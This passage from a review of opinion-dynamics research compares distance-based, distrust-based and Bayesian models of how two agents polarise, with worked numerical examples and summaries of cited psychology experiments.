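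*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* obtains the same symmetry between opinion and trust from a different starting point, so it may not be an accident of Martins's two types. Each agent is a very small neural network with a list of adjustable weights, w. An issue is a list of numbers, x, and the agent is for or against it depending on the sign of the weighted sum w·x. The listener treats the speaker's opinion as the right answer, possibly flipped by noise, and distrust is the listener's estimate of how often that flip happens. The update is Bayesian, except that the listener's beliefs are approximated by a bell curve after every message.

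Two numbers determine each update:

- h_w measures how strongly the listener agrees with the message. It is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement, and its size reflects how sure the listener is.
- h_μ measures how strongly the listener distrusts the speaker. It is negative for trust.

Each of them is an average estimate divided by √(1 + the listener's uncertainty about that estimate), which puts them on a common scale. The function Φ, the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, turns them into probabilities. Φ(h_w) is the probability the listener gives to the message being correct, and Φ(h_μ) is the probability that the channel flipped it. The probability of hearing the message at all is then

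Z = Φ(h_w) + Φ(h_μ) − 2Φ(h_w)Φ(h_μ)

and opinion and distrust change in proportion to

F_w = [1 − 2Φ(h_μ)] × g(h_w)/Z

F_μ = [1 − 2Φ(h_w)] × g(h_μ)/Z

where g is the height of the bell curve, which is greatest at zero. Swapping h_w and h_μ turns one formula into the other, just as swapping p and τ does in Martins's model.

If τ is the probability that the channel did not flip the message, the factor in square brackets in F_w is 2τ − 1, so distrust reverses learning here too. The sign of the corresponding factor in F_μ depends on whether the agents agree, so agreement lowers distrust and disagreement raises it. Dividing by Z makes both changes larger when the message is surprising. Because g shrinks quickly as its argument moves away from zero, whichever number the listener is surer of hardly changes.

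Suppose Ann is at 80% with a trust of 60%, her uncertainty about each is 1, and she hears "no". Under this rule, h_w is −0.84, h_μ is −0.25 and Z is 0.44. F_w is then 0.13 and F_μ is 0.53, so her distrust changes about four times as much as her opinion. After the message, her opinion is about 78% and her trust is about 50%. A second "no" leaves her opinion at 78% and lowers her trust to 41%. If she had started with an opinion of 60% and a trust of 80%, the first "no" would have lowered her opinion to about 50% and her trust to about 78%. Martins's rules with α = 0.7 give similar figures. In a test of the two formulas on a language model, most of the measured changes went in the predicted direction.

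*Frustration, glassy behavior and dynamical annealing in societies of Neural Networks* (Alves and Caticha, 2021) describes the outcome as depending on what the listener blames for a surprise. Suppose a listener is almost certain of her opinion (h_w = 6, or about one chance in a billion of being wrong) and hears somebody agree with her. If she trusts the speaker, she is not surprised and nothing changes. If she distrusts him with an h_μ of up to about 5.5, she decides she was wrong about him. If h_μ is above about 6.5, she decides she was wrong about the issue and starts to learn the opposite of what he says. Between these values, she is about equally sure of both, so she cannot tell which to blame and becomes much less certain about both.

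In the neural-network rule, the change in distrust is also proportional to how uncertain the listener is about it, a factor that Martins's model lacks. Two people could both give Ben a 60% chance of being reliable, one after a brief meeting and the other after years of working with him. The second person's trust barely moves when he says "no". If she had no uncertainty about that 60%, her trust would stay there and a long enough run of "no"s would change her mind, even if she started out 80% sure of "yes". Comparing opinion with trust therefore predicts the outcome only if both are about equally easy to shift.

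The rule also splits listeners who never talk to each other. Alves and Caticha (2021), in *Homo Entropicus, the emotional agent and societies of Neural Networks*, simulated 300 students learning from one teacher whose views were fixed. The students had varying amounts of prior knowledge and distrust of the teacher, and were graded by how close their weights came to what the teacher was trying to teach. The class divided into students with good grades who trusted the teacher and students with bad grades who did not, and both groups became surer of their answers. The point between them, with no relevant knowledge and neither trust nor distrust, was unstable in the same way as the 50% point in Martins's model. Some students who initially knew the subject well finished near the bottom because they strongly distrusted the teacher, while some who initially knew it poorly did well because their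 distrust was weak.

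## The view that opinions too far apart push each other away

The distrust account requires Ann to have a view about how often Ben is right. This makes sense for a claim like "the bridge will open on schedule", which will turn out to be true or false, but less sense for the question of how much the town should spend on bridges, because no later event will show who was right. On the distance account, Ann moves away from Ben's position if she notices that it is too far from hers. Most of these models therefore represent an opinion as a position on a scale, not a probability.

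### Social judgement theory

The idea comes from the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland. Their social judgement theory divides the possible positions on an issue into three zones. The latitude of acceptance contains the position a person likes best and any others she finds acceptable. The latitude of rejection contains the positions she finds objectionable, and the latitude of non-commitment contains the rest.

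In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif explains how to measure these zones. In the month before the 1956 US presidential election, 406 students read nine statements, ranging from one that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to one that a Democratic victory was. They marked the most acceptable statement, any others they could accept, the most objectionable one, and any others they objected to. The statements they left unmarked made up the latitude of non-commitment.

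Two people with the same favourite position can have very different latitudes. Sherif argues that strongly committed people accept less and reject more. In one of his studies with Hovland, 300 students sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into as many categories as they liked. Students with strong views tended to use only three or four categories, and put a disproportionate number of statements into the one furthest from their own view. They mostly placed neutral statements on the opposing side. Sherif explains this by saying that such attitudes are part of a person's identity, which psychologists call ego-involvement. A Baptist says "I am a Baptist" rather than that he has formed a positive opinion of a particular church, and a disrespectful remark about that church hurts him.

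The claim that distant positions push people away is partly based on an analogy with physical judgements. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, asked six students to rate weights between 55 and 141 grams from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). The students then rated the weights again, and before each one they lifted an "anchor" that the experimenters told them to call a 6. When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the students' ratings moved up towards it. When it was much heavier, up to 347 grams, their ratings moved down, away from it. Sherif and colleagues suggested that the boomerang effect, in which an attempt at persuasion strengthens the listener's original view, might work in a similar way.

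The analogy between weights and opinions is fairly loose. If 347 grams is a 6, a student can sensibly call 141 grams a 2 or a 3 without feeling that the weight has become any lighter. *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) uses "contrast" for a change in perception, where the listener sees a distant opinion as even further away than it is. In a boomerang effect, the listener changes her own opinion.

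Modellers also interpret the theory differently. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, take it to mean that a message in the latitude of rejection has little effect, while Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, take it to mean that the listener is likely to move away. If the first interpretation is right, a pair who start far apart will stay roughly where they are, as they do in bounded confidence models. The pair can polarise only if the second is right.

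### A pair that attracts and repels

Jager and Amblard place opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and give each agent two thresholds, U for the edge of the latitude of acceptance and T for the start of the latitude of rejection. When Ann meets Ben:

- if the gap between them is less than U, new A = A + μ(B − A)
- if the gap is more than T, new A = A − μ(B − A)
- otherwise, Ann does not move.

Ben follows the same rule, which is bounded confidence with repulsion added. Jager and Amblard set μ at 0.1, so each agent moves by a tenth of the gap. The gap shrinks by a fifth when the two agents move toward each other and widens by a fifth when they move apart.

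Suppose that U and T are both 1, so there is no latitude of non-commitment. One pair starts at 0.6 and −0.6, and another at 0.4 and −0.4:

| Round | Gap, starting from ±0.6 | Gap, starting from ±0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2 (both at the ends) | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.09 |

The first pair would be 2.07 apart after three rounds, but opinions cannot go past the ends of the scale. The second pair converges on 0. Near the threshold, a small difference in starting opinions changes the outcome. A pair at 0.501 and −0.501 reaches the ends of the scale in four rounds, while a pair at 0.499 and −0.499 comes to complete agreement. Two agents who start at random positions on the scale polarise a quarter of the time.

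These agents can polarise even when they start on the same side of neutral. Suppose Ann is at 0.9, Ben is at 0.2, and they repel each other at any gap above 0.6. Ben mildly agrees with Ann, but the gap between them is 0.7, so they push each other away. He drops below zero in the third round and reaches −1 in the tenth.

Jager and Amblard represent high ego-involvement by setting T close to U, which leaves little or no latitude of non-commitment. If U is 0.4 and T is 0.6, two agents less than 0.4 apart end up agreeing, two agents between 0.4 and 0.6 apart never move, and two agents more than 0.6 apart end up at opposite extremes.

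A more surprising result is that the two can agree on an extreme opinion if only one of them is highly involved. Suppose Ann has these thresholds, while Ben accepts anything within 1.2 of his own position. They start at 0.4 and −0.4. In each round Ann moves 0.08 away from Ben and Ben moves 0.08 towards her, so the gap stays at 0.8 until Ann reaches the end of the scale in the eighth round. Ben then gets close enough for her to accept him, and they meet at about 0.82, on Ann's side and further out than she started.

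Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe (2020), in *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models*, use a different rule for repulsion, in which each agent moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. With a fraction of 0.1, Ann and Ben would go from ±0.6 to ±0.64, then ±0.68, approaching the ends without reaching them. They prove that if agents share one threshold, with attraction below it and repulsion above it, total agreement and total polarisation are the only possible outcomes for any finite group. For a pair, this is because a gap below the threshold keeps shrinking and a gap above it keeps growing. Their proof does not cover agents with a latitude of non-commitment, who can get stuck between agreement and polarisation.

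Besides social judgement theory, *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) lists cognitive dissonance theory, which concerns the discomfort of conflicting beliefs, and self-categorisation theory, which concerns how people define themselves as members of groups, as justifications for repulsion. If group membership matters, the side Ben is on may be more important than how far away he is. In *Opinion Dynamics in Populations of Converging and Polarizing Agents*, Toshniwal and Santos (2023) simulate agents like this, who strengthen their own opinion whenever they hear from somebody on the other side of neutral. Two of them starting at 0.1 and −0.1 would drive each other outwards, whereas Jager and Amblard's agents would quickly agree.

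### Ishii's signed trust

Akira Ishii's models are in between the distance and distrust accounts. Each agent has a fixed coefficient for the other, D, which is positive for trust and negative for distrust. In *Opinion Dynamics Theory for Analysis of Consensus Formation and Division of Opinion*, which Ishii wrote with Yasuko Kawahata, the core of the rule is:

new A = A + D × B

This is the same arithmetic as a pair who keep adding each other's log-odds, but here A and B are positions on a scale without ends. If D is −0.1 for both and they start at 0.5 and −0.5, each opinion's distance from zero grows by a tenth every round, without limit. With positive trust, the same pair moves towards zero. Ishii and Kawahata count the unlimited growth as an advantage, since it can describe opinions that keep getting more extreme. They also find that if A and B both strongly trust a third agent, both move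 towards that agent's opinion despite distrusting each other. They give Nelson Mandela as an example of such a mediator.

In this rule, Ben's influence on Ann depends on how far his opinion is from neutral, not on how far it is from hers. If his opinion is −0.05, Ann hardly reacts to him, however extreme her own opinion is.

Ishii added distance in a later version, which the blog post *A. Ishii trust and suspicion model* describes for two agents:

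new A = A + D × Φ × (B − A)

Φ is close to 1 when the gap is small and falls towards 0 when the gap passes a limit ε. Suppose D is −0.1 for both, ε is 1, and Φ drops from 1 to 0 at the limit. If Ann and Ben start at 0.2 and −0.2, the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.19 in six rounds, and then they stop at about ±0.6 because they no longer pay attention to each other. Here distrust starts the repulsion and distance ends it, whereas in Jager and Amblard's model distance starts it.

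If Ann distrusts Ben but he trusts her, her opinion moves away from his and his follows. Something similar happens in Jager and Amblard's model when Ann is highly involved and Ben is tolerant. In Ishii's version, her opinion can move away from his even if the two start close together.

### Confirmation bias and repeated persuasion

Confirmation bias is the tendency to treat new information in a way that favours existing beliefs. Allahverdyan and Galstyan modelled it by representing an opinion as a probability, or a spread of probability over several possibilities. They wanted agents not to react to an opinion that is identical to their own or has nothing in common with it.

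For a yes-or-no claim, let p be Ann's probability and q be Ben's. She first mixes the two, with a weight ε on her own opinion that is lower if she finds Ben more credible:

m = εp + (1 − ε)q

She then pulls the mixture back towards her original opinion:

new odds = √(old odds × odds of m)

Her new log-odds are therefore halfway between her old log-odds and those of the mixture. If Ann is at 70%, Ben is at 30% and ε is 0.5, the mixture is 50% and she ends at 60%. If she had averaged the two opinions with the same weights, she would have moved to 50%.

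With ε at 0.5, how far Ann moves depends on the size of the disagreement:

| Ann | Ben | Ann after one message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10% | 75% | 15 points |
| 99% | 1% | 91% | 8 points |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 97% | 3 points |

Allahverdyan and Galstyan report the same shape in persuasion experiments, where opinions changed most at intermediate distances. This distance effect is not repulsion, because Ann always moves towards Ben, although very little if he is far away.

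If Ben keeps repeating 30%, Ann goes from 70% to 60%, 53%, 47%, 43% and 40%, and eventually reaches 30%. Allahverdyan and Galstyan prove that she always ends at Ben's opinion if ε is between 0 and 1 and neither of them is certain. They present this as an advantage over Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian who double counted the repetitions would become certain. A later message can change Ann's opinion more than the first. If she starts at 99% and Ben keeps saying 1%, her first four changes are about 8, 16, 17 and 15 points, because each change makes his opinion seem less remote.

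When both agents use this rule, starting at 70% and 30% with ε at 0.5, their log-odds halve each round, so they move to 60% and 40%, then 55% and 45%. This kind of confirmation bias slows agreement but doesn't prevent it.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan produce a boomerang effect by letting ε go above 1, which they interpret as very low credibility. With ε at 1.5, the "mixture" of 70% and 30% is 90%, and Ann goes up to 82%. If Ben does the same, the next mixture is 114% for yes and −14% for no, and the rule drops the minus sign. Ann and Ben then settle at about 85% and 15%. Strangely, weaker repulsion takes them further apart, and with ε at 1.1 they would settle at about 96% and 4%. Allahverdyan and Galstyan acknowledge that the negative probabilities have no generally accepted interpretation, so these end points are probably not worth taking seriously. More important for the distance account,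 their agents move away from a source because they find it too low in credibility, rather than because its opinion is too far from theirs.

### Biased assimilation

Biased assimilation means giving more weight to whatever fits one's present opinion. People with opposite views can then draw opposite conclusions from the same mixed evidence, even if neither moves away from anything. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, add this to the averaging model. An opinion x is a position from 0 to 1, which they interpret as a degree of support for the position at 1. If Ben's opinion is s, Ann takes it as s units of support for 1 and 1 − s units of support for 0. She scales these by x^b and (1 − x)^b, where b is her bias:

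new x = (wx + x^b s) / (w + x^b s + (1 − x)^b (1 − s))

Here w is the weight she puts on her own opinion, and the weight on Ben's opinion is 1. With b = 0, this is ordinary averaging. With b = 1, an agent at 0.7 accepts 70% of the support for her side and 30% of the support for the other. With b = 3, she accepts 34% and 3%.

The table shows what happens to Ann if she is at 0.7, Ben is at 0.3 and w is 1:

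| b | Support for 1 that Ann accepts | Support for 0 that Ann accepts | Ann's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.063 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.72 |

The dividing line is b = 2. To see why, suppose Ann is at x and Ben is at 1 − x. The support Ann accepts for 1 is x^b(1 − x), and the support she accepts for 0 is (1 − x)^b x. The ratio between them is

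(x / (1 − x))^(b − 1)

Her own opinion corresponds to a ratio of x/(1 − x). If b is below 2, the exponent is below 1, so the material she accepts is less extreme than her opinion and she moves towards the middle. If b is above 2, the material is more extreme than her opinion and she moves outwards. Ben does the same on his side, so they meet at 0.5 when b is below 2, stay where they are when b is 2, and go to 1 and 0 when b is above 2. The weight w affects only the speed, except that if both b and w are 0 they swap opinions forever.

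This result depends on Ann and Ben being exactly balanced. If Ann starts at 0.8 and Ben at 0.3, with b = 3 and w = 1, they first move apart, and Ben falls to 0.29 after three rounds. But Ann becomes extreme faster, so Ben hears less and less support for his own side. His opinion then rises, passes 0.5 in the fifteenth round and follows hers to 1. With b = 1, a pair at 0.7 and 0.4 also ends at 1, but sooner. Any b above 0 makes agreement reinforce itself, so two agents who are both at 0.7 with b = 1 move to 0.75 in one round and keep rising. Both agents in an unbalanced pair therefore always end at the same extreme, on the side of whoever started further from the middle, although a nearly balanced pair with a high b could first spend hundreds of rounds close to opposite extremes.

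A pair who listen only to each other are therefore hard to polarise permanently by biased assimilation, but they polarise much more easily when both hear a third source that does not change. Dandekar and colleagues, who designed the model to reproduce the result of the death penalty experiment, prove that an agent with b above 1 in a fixed environment moves to 1 if she starts above a threshold and to 0 if she starts below it. If the environment is evenly mixed, the threshold is 0.5, so Ann at 0.7 and Ben at 0.3 go to opposite ends even if b is only 1.1. If Ben were a fixed source at 0.3 and b were 3, Ann's threshold would be about 0.6. Dandekar and colleagues also find that b = 1 is enough for two equal and opposite camps to polarise in networks where people have more like-minded contacts than opposed ones.

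Starnini and colleagues distinguish biased assimilation from bounded confidence. Under biased assimilation, Ann always listens to Ben, and her bias depends on her own position rather than the gap between them. If her position is 0.5, she has no bias, however far away Ben is.

### Telling distance from distrust

These accounts make different predictions about how Ann will respond to one opinion from Ben, provided that the experimenter varies how far it is from hers. Suppose Ann's opinion is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance column below uses Jager and Amblard's rule with a single threshold of 0.5, and the biased assimilation column uses b = 3 and w = 1. The distrust column assumes that Ann thinks Ben is wrong more often than right, and that she takes any opinion above 0.5 as a "yes" and any below it as a "no".

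| Ben's opinion | Distance | Biased assimilation | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Ann goes down |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.72 | Ann goes up |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | Ann goes up |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.68 | Ann goes up |

On the distance account, Ann moves towards a moderate opponent and away from an extreme one. Biased assimilation has the reverse effect, because she can pick out some support for her view from a moderate opponent but none from an opponent at 0. If she distrusts Ben, she moves away from him whether he is moderate or extreme, and she also becomes less sure of her view when he mildly agrees with her. His mild agreement is probably the best test of distrust, because the distance account gives people no reason to move away from somebody close to them.

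A second test is to keep the opinion the same and change who holds it. If Ann moves away from an opinion of 0.1 when it comes from a political opponent, but towards it when it comes from a friend, distance cannot be the whole explanation. Experimenters should assign the opinions to speakers at random, because in ordinary life the people whose opinions are furthest from Ann's are often the people she trusts least. Allahverdyan and Galstyan report that experiments did not confirm the early suggestion that messages in the latitude of rejection cause boomerang effects. The clearer cases they cite involve more than distance, because the message used insulting language, the listeners had already announced their opinion in public, or voters heard criticism of a candidate they had chosen.

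Timing could also help show whether distance or distrust pushes Ann away. In Martins's model with mirror-image types, if Ann starts out trusting Ben, she moves away from him only once disagreement has lowered her trust. If distance is responsible, a stranger's first message should already push her away. However, Ann might distrust the stranger from that first message, because she takes an extreme opinion as a sign that he is unreliable. To test for this, experimenters could show her the stranger's record on unrelated questions that have known answers. If a good record stops her from moving away, the cause was distrust, and if she still moves away, distance is the better explanation.

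## Whether it is rational to polarise in this way

Olsson and others argue that Ann and Ben can reach opposite extremes without reasoning badly. Whether this is true depends partly on what "rational" means. In this debate it usually means applying Bayes' rule to coherent starting beliefs, including beliefs about who is reliable.

### The same evidence read in opposite ways

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that Bayes' rule sometimes requires two people to move apart after seeing the same evidence, which psychologists have often treated as irrational. In the paper's example, Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished, and Alice and Bob both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

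Jern and his co-authors also work out when this can happen, assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how probable the evidence would be under every combination of circumstances and differ only in how likely they think each circumstance is. Their opinions can then move in opposite directions only if the evidence depends on something besides the claim itself, such as who is playing white. The same condition applies when one person's opinion rises and the other's falls until they meet, so anyone who thinks this kind of convergence can be rational should accept that divergence can be too.

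Jern and his co-authors apply this to the death penalty experiment, in which people read one study on each side and became surer of their original views. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it does not. Bob thinks the opposite on both points. They agree that if the experts are right, 90% of studies get the right answer, and that if the experts are wrong, research is biased and only half of them do. One study on each side is evidence that the experts are wrong, since those two results have a probability of 25% if the experts are wrong and 9% if they are right. Because Alice and Bob each think the experts disagree with them, Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

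This can only take them so far apart. If conflicting studies kept arriving in equal numbers, Alice and Bob would both become certain that the experts were wrong. But Alice would never go above 94%, because she was only 80% sure what the experts thought.

To see whether such cases are rare, Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for the kinds of situation that allow divergence. Two simulated people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the kind of situation and how the probabilities were drawn. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the death penalty experiment do not rule out that participants reasoned like Alice and Bob.

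They also controlled the background beliefs in an experiment, telling 417 people how common four diseases were and then giving them two contradictory test results for a patient. For some participants, one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one, so the correct response was to dismiss the result for the rare disease and become surer of the original diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became surer, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less sure. The background beliefs therefore affected people in the predicted direction, but many did not follow Bayes' rule.

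### John and Mary

Olsson applies the same reasoning to beliefs about a source. Mary is 75% sure of a claim and John is 25% sure. Both hear the same source repeatedly say the claim is true. Neither knows whether the source is reliable, so each spreads their trust evenly around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The first "yes" does not change either opinion, because both think the source is no better than a coin flip on average. But Mary expected a good source to say "yes", so her trust rises to 51%, while John's falls to 49%. The second "yes" then raises Mary's opinion to 75.7% and lowers John's to 24.3%. After 20 rounds, Mary is almost certain that the claim is true and John is almost certain that it is false. If Mary's trust starts at 54% and John's at 46%, their opinions begin to diverge with the first message.

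Olsson argues that polarising can also be rational in a second sense, because it can make a group more accurate. He assumes the claim is true and measures accuracy by the average probability John and Mary give it. If John starts at 10% and Mary at 75%, the average rises from 42.5% to 50% as they polarise. But if John starts at 25% and Mary at 90%, it falls from 57.5% to 50%.

This is a poor measure of accuracy because it rewards overconfidence. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim would expect a better score by pretending to be certain. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, use the squared distance between an opinion and the truth, which does not have this problem. By that measure, the pair become less accurate in all three of Olsson's cases:

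| Mary's start | John's start | Average probability given to the truth | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 50% → 50% | 0.31 → 0.50 |
| 90% | 25% | 57.5% → 50% | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| 75% | 10% | 42.5% → 50% | 0.44 → 0.50 |

Olsson adds that average accuracy and polarisation often rise together in larger Laputa simulations. In the case of John and Mary, though, average accuracy rises only because John started further from the middle than Mary, and one of them becomes certain of the truth while the other becomes certain of a falsehood.

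### Looking for the cause

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2021), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested how often Laputa agents polarise. They simulated 285 kinds of 50-member group, combining five patterns of starting opinion with 57 settings for how much members trusted each other and their own investigations. They ran each kind for 30 rounds and averaged the results over 20,000 runs. Every kind polarised to some degree, and most polarised as much as possible.

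They then looked for the cause by changing parts of the model:

- **Trust updating.** Groups still polarised when trust stayed fixed, although more slowly.
- **Repetition.** Groups still polarised fully when agents could not speak again until they had a new result from their own investigation.
- **Network density.** Having many connections between agents was not the cause either.

The rule that agents may speak again only after getting new evidence does not stop double counting. Suppose Ben has four results against a claim and has told Ann "no". He then gets a result in favour, which lets him speak again. He still thinks the claim is false, so he says "no" again. Ann counts this as another independent report against the claim, although Ben's only new evidence supports it.

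Pallavicini and colleagues conclude that Laputa agents are not fully rational because they ignore higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one is reasoning. If Ann thinks Ben is as careful as she is and he disagrees with her, she should lower her trust in both his abilities and her own, but Laputa agents lower their trust only in the other person.

Olsson replies that self-trust cannot be the cause, because agents polarise even when nobody investigates anything. In Laputa, self-trust only affects how agents treat the results of their own investigations, so lowering it changes nothing when they have no such results. He attributes polarisation to two other features, which he considers reasonable. Agents judge a source by whether its messages are what they expected, and they allow for the possibility that it is systematically wrong.

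Olsson's reply works against the narrow version of the proposal. But Ann also used her own abilities to form her present opinion, and if she has reason to doubt them, she should be less sure of that opinion even if she never investigates again. Pallavicini and colleagues did not give an exact rule for this adjustment, so nobody knows whether it would prevent polarisation.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees

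A more basic problem with Ann judging Ben by whether he agrees with her is that she often has nothing to check him against except what she already believes. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare this with judging sources by outcomes, as when a company checks a pregnancy test against later births. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* describes the resulting feedback loop between Ann's opinion and her trust in Ben.

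In the 2018 simulations, isolated agents who updated their trust did about as well as agents who assumed their source was right 66% of the time, and slightly worse when the source was quite reliable. They did somewhat better when they started with accurate background knowledge. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, found that updating trust can also split a population whose members never talk to each other. All the agents started at 50% and got evidence of the same quality, but some ended above 99.9% and others below 0.1%. This never happened to isolated agents with fixed trust.

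Hahn and her co-authors still think that polarisation can arise rationally, because accuracy is their agents' only goal. This is a good reason not to accuse polarised people of wishful thinking, but people who want the truth can still use evidence badly.

Ann can trust Ben less for saying something she thinks is false without reasoning in a circle. She goes wrong, as Martins's agents do, if she forgets where that lower trust came from when she interprets his next statement. This mistake alone makes John and Mary polarise. At the start, Mary thinks the source is as likely to be right 60% of the time as to be wrong 60% of the time, and likewise for every other rate. For her, any series of answers is therefore equally probable whether the claim is true or false. If she and John each kept track of how their opinion and their trust depended on each other, she would stay at 75% and he would stay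 at 25%, however many times the source said "yes".

Merdes and colleagues raise the related worry that, in Laputa, an agent's starting beliefs can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. They conclude that neither Laputa nor its main rival, in which an unreliable source answers at random, solves the problem of judging a source's reliability from its testimony alone.

### Foreseeing one's own change

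Standard Bayesians can never expect their opinions to move in a particular direction, but Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that people often expect this. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether philosophers should distinguish between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but he could predict that he would probably come to accept the distinction at Oxford and reject it at Harvard.

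Dorst argues that models like Jern's do not explain this kind of polarisation. An outsider who knows what the evidence will be can predict that two people will move apart, but the two people cannot predict it themselves. The version of John and Mary in which her trust is 54% and his is 46% shows why. If the source says "yes", they go to 78% and 22%, but if it says "no", they go to 72% and 28%. Each thinks there is a 52% chance of a "yes", so Mary's expected opinion is still 75% and John's is still 25%.

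The original version breaks this rule when the source keeps repeating itself. Suppose Mary knows that the source will give the same answer every time, but not which answer. If it keeps saying "yes", she comes to trust it, and if it keeps saying "no", she comes to distrust it. Either way, she becomes surer of the claim by exactly the same amount, so she can tell in advance that she will end up almost certain of it. No Bayesian could be in this position, so Mary's reasoning is not Bayesian over the whole conversation, even though each step uses Bayes' rule.

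Dorst thinks that foreseeable polarisation can be rational anyway, because evidence can be ambiguous. He gives the example of deciding whether a row of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If Ann finds a word, she knows the answer. If she does not, she cannot tell whether there is no word or she has missed it. Suppose half of these puzzles have a solution and she finds half of the solutions. A standard Bayesian would be 100% confident that there is a word after finding one and 33% confident after failing, so their expected confidence would stay at the original 50%. Dorst argues that someone who is unsure how to interpret a failure should stay closer to 50%. If Ann drops only to 45%, her expected confidence rises to 59%.

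Dorst proves that updates of this kind can be expected to improve accuracy, although a long series of them can foreseeably polarise people. His argument depends on the claim that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports. If Ann knew how often she missed words, 33% would be the right answer. The argument also fits conversations in which Ben gives reasons better than those in which he only says "no", because Ann may find it easier to spot flaws in reasons she disagrees with.

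### What a second statement is worth

In both Laputa and Martins's model, an agent treats a repeated opinion as a fresh report. An ideal agent would ask what had changed since the last one. If Ben says "no", hears Ann say "yes" and says "no" again, she learns that his opinion was firm enough to survive her disagreement. This is usually weak evidence, and after a few rounds she learns nothing more from his repeating it. In Olsson's example, the source is certain from the start and never hears from John or Mary, so they do not learn even this much from its later statements.

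Olsson defends repeated updating by saying that each message stands for a new argument, but this makes it reasonable to keep updating only while the speaker has new arguments to give. He defends treating different speakers as independent by saying that people usually assume they are. That may be a good reason to include the assumption in a model of real people, but it does not show that ideally rational people would polarise.

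People take connections between speakers into account when told about them. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, told 351 British participants that three commentators thought a politician was guilty of misconduct and three thought him innocent. They described one trio as having similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, and the other as having different ones. The varied trio moved opinions by 9 points out of 100 on average, and the similar trio by 4. Two people who disagree about which trio is more independent can therefore hear the same six opinions and move apart. Young and colleagues argue that this disagreement can itself result from Bayesian reasoning, because a group whose claim seems false is more likely to be relying on a shared source.

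In *Rational Polarization*, Assaad and Hahn (2024) doubt that Laputa agents are rational, because these agents lose track of the evidence behind each other's opinions. The agents in their own model exchange labelled pieces of evidence, ignore any they have already seen, and all interpret the evidence in the same way. When these agents passed on everything they knew, all 50 reached the same opinion in every run. When they shared only the strongest evidence for their own side, they often settled on a range of opinions, most well short of certainty.

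Two agents can also stay divided if each shares only their strongest evidence. Suppose Ann has two pieces of evidence for a claim, which multiply the odds by 4 and 3, and Ben has two equally strong pieces against it. Starting from even odds, Ann is at 92% and Ben at 8%. If each shares only the stronger piece, they move to 75% and 25% and stop there, because neither has stronger evidence left to share. If they shared everything, both would be at 50%. Assaad and Hahn consider it reasonable to share only the best evidence, since people have limited time. In this example, doing so still leaves Ann and Ben closer together than they started.

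The table compares the models with an ideal Bayesian who has the same starting beliefs and remembers how opinion and trust are connected. Mary hears "yes" and Ann hears "no". The distrustful Ann, from the Laputa example, expects Ben to be right 38% of the time. The trusting Ann, from Martins's model, gives Ben a 60% chance of being trustworthy.

| Listener | Start | Model's rules, many statements | Ideal, if later statements are repeats | Ideal, if every statement is a fresh report |
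|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 75% | almost 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Distrustful Ann | 70% | almost 100% | 79% | 84% |
| Trusting Ann | 80% | almost 100% | 77% | 73% |

If Ben is the mirror image of the distrustful Ann, one exchange takes them from 70% and 30% to 79% and 21%. Both this divergence and the disagreement that follows are consistent with Bayes' rule, and the disagreement could last forever if they have no other way to find out which of them is reliable. If Ben instead mirrors the trusting Ann, they end up slightly closer together, but they can also go on disagreeing indefinitely.

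An ideal pair could get close to opposite extremes only if they distrusted each other extremely from the start. If Ann started out 99% sure that Ben was usually wrong, and he kept giving her fresh reports, her confidence in her own view would approach 99.6% instead of 84%. Olsson accepts starting beliefs like this because the traditional Bayesian view only requires them to be coherent. On a stricter view of rationality, Ann would also need a good reason to be so sure about Ben before he had said anything.

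## What experiments on people show

Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether real people in Ann and Ben's position move apart, rationally or not. The answer depends heavily on what they measure. People can come to dislike each other without changing their opinions, and they can say their opinions have changed when before-and-after measurements show no such change.

### Reactions to a distant opinion

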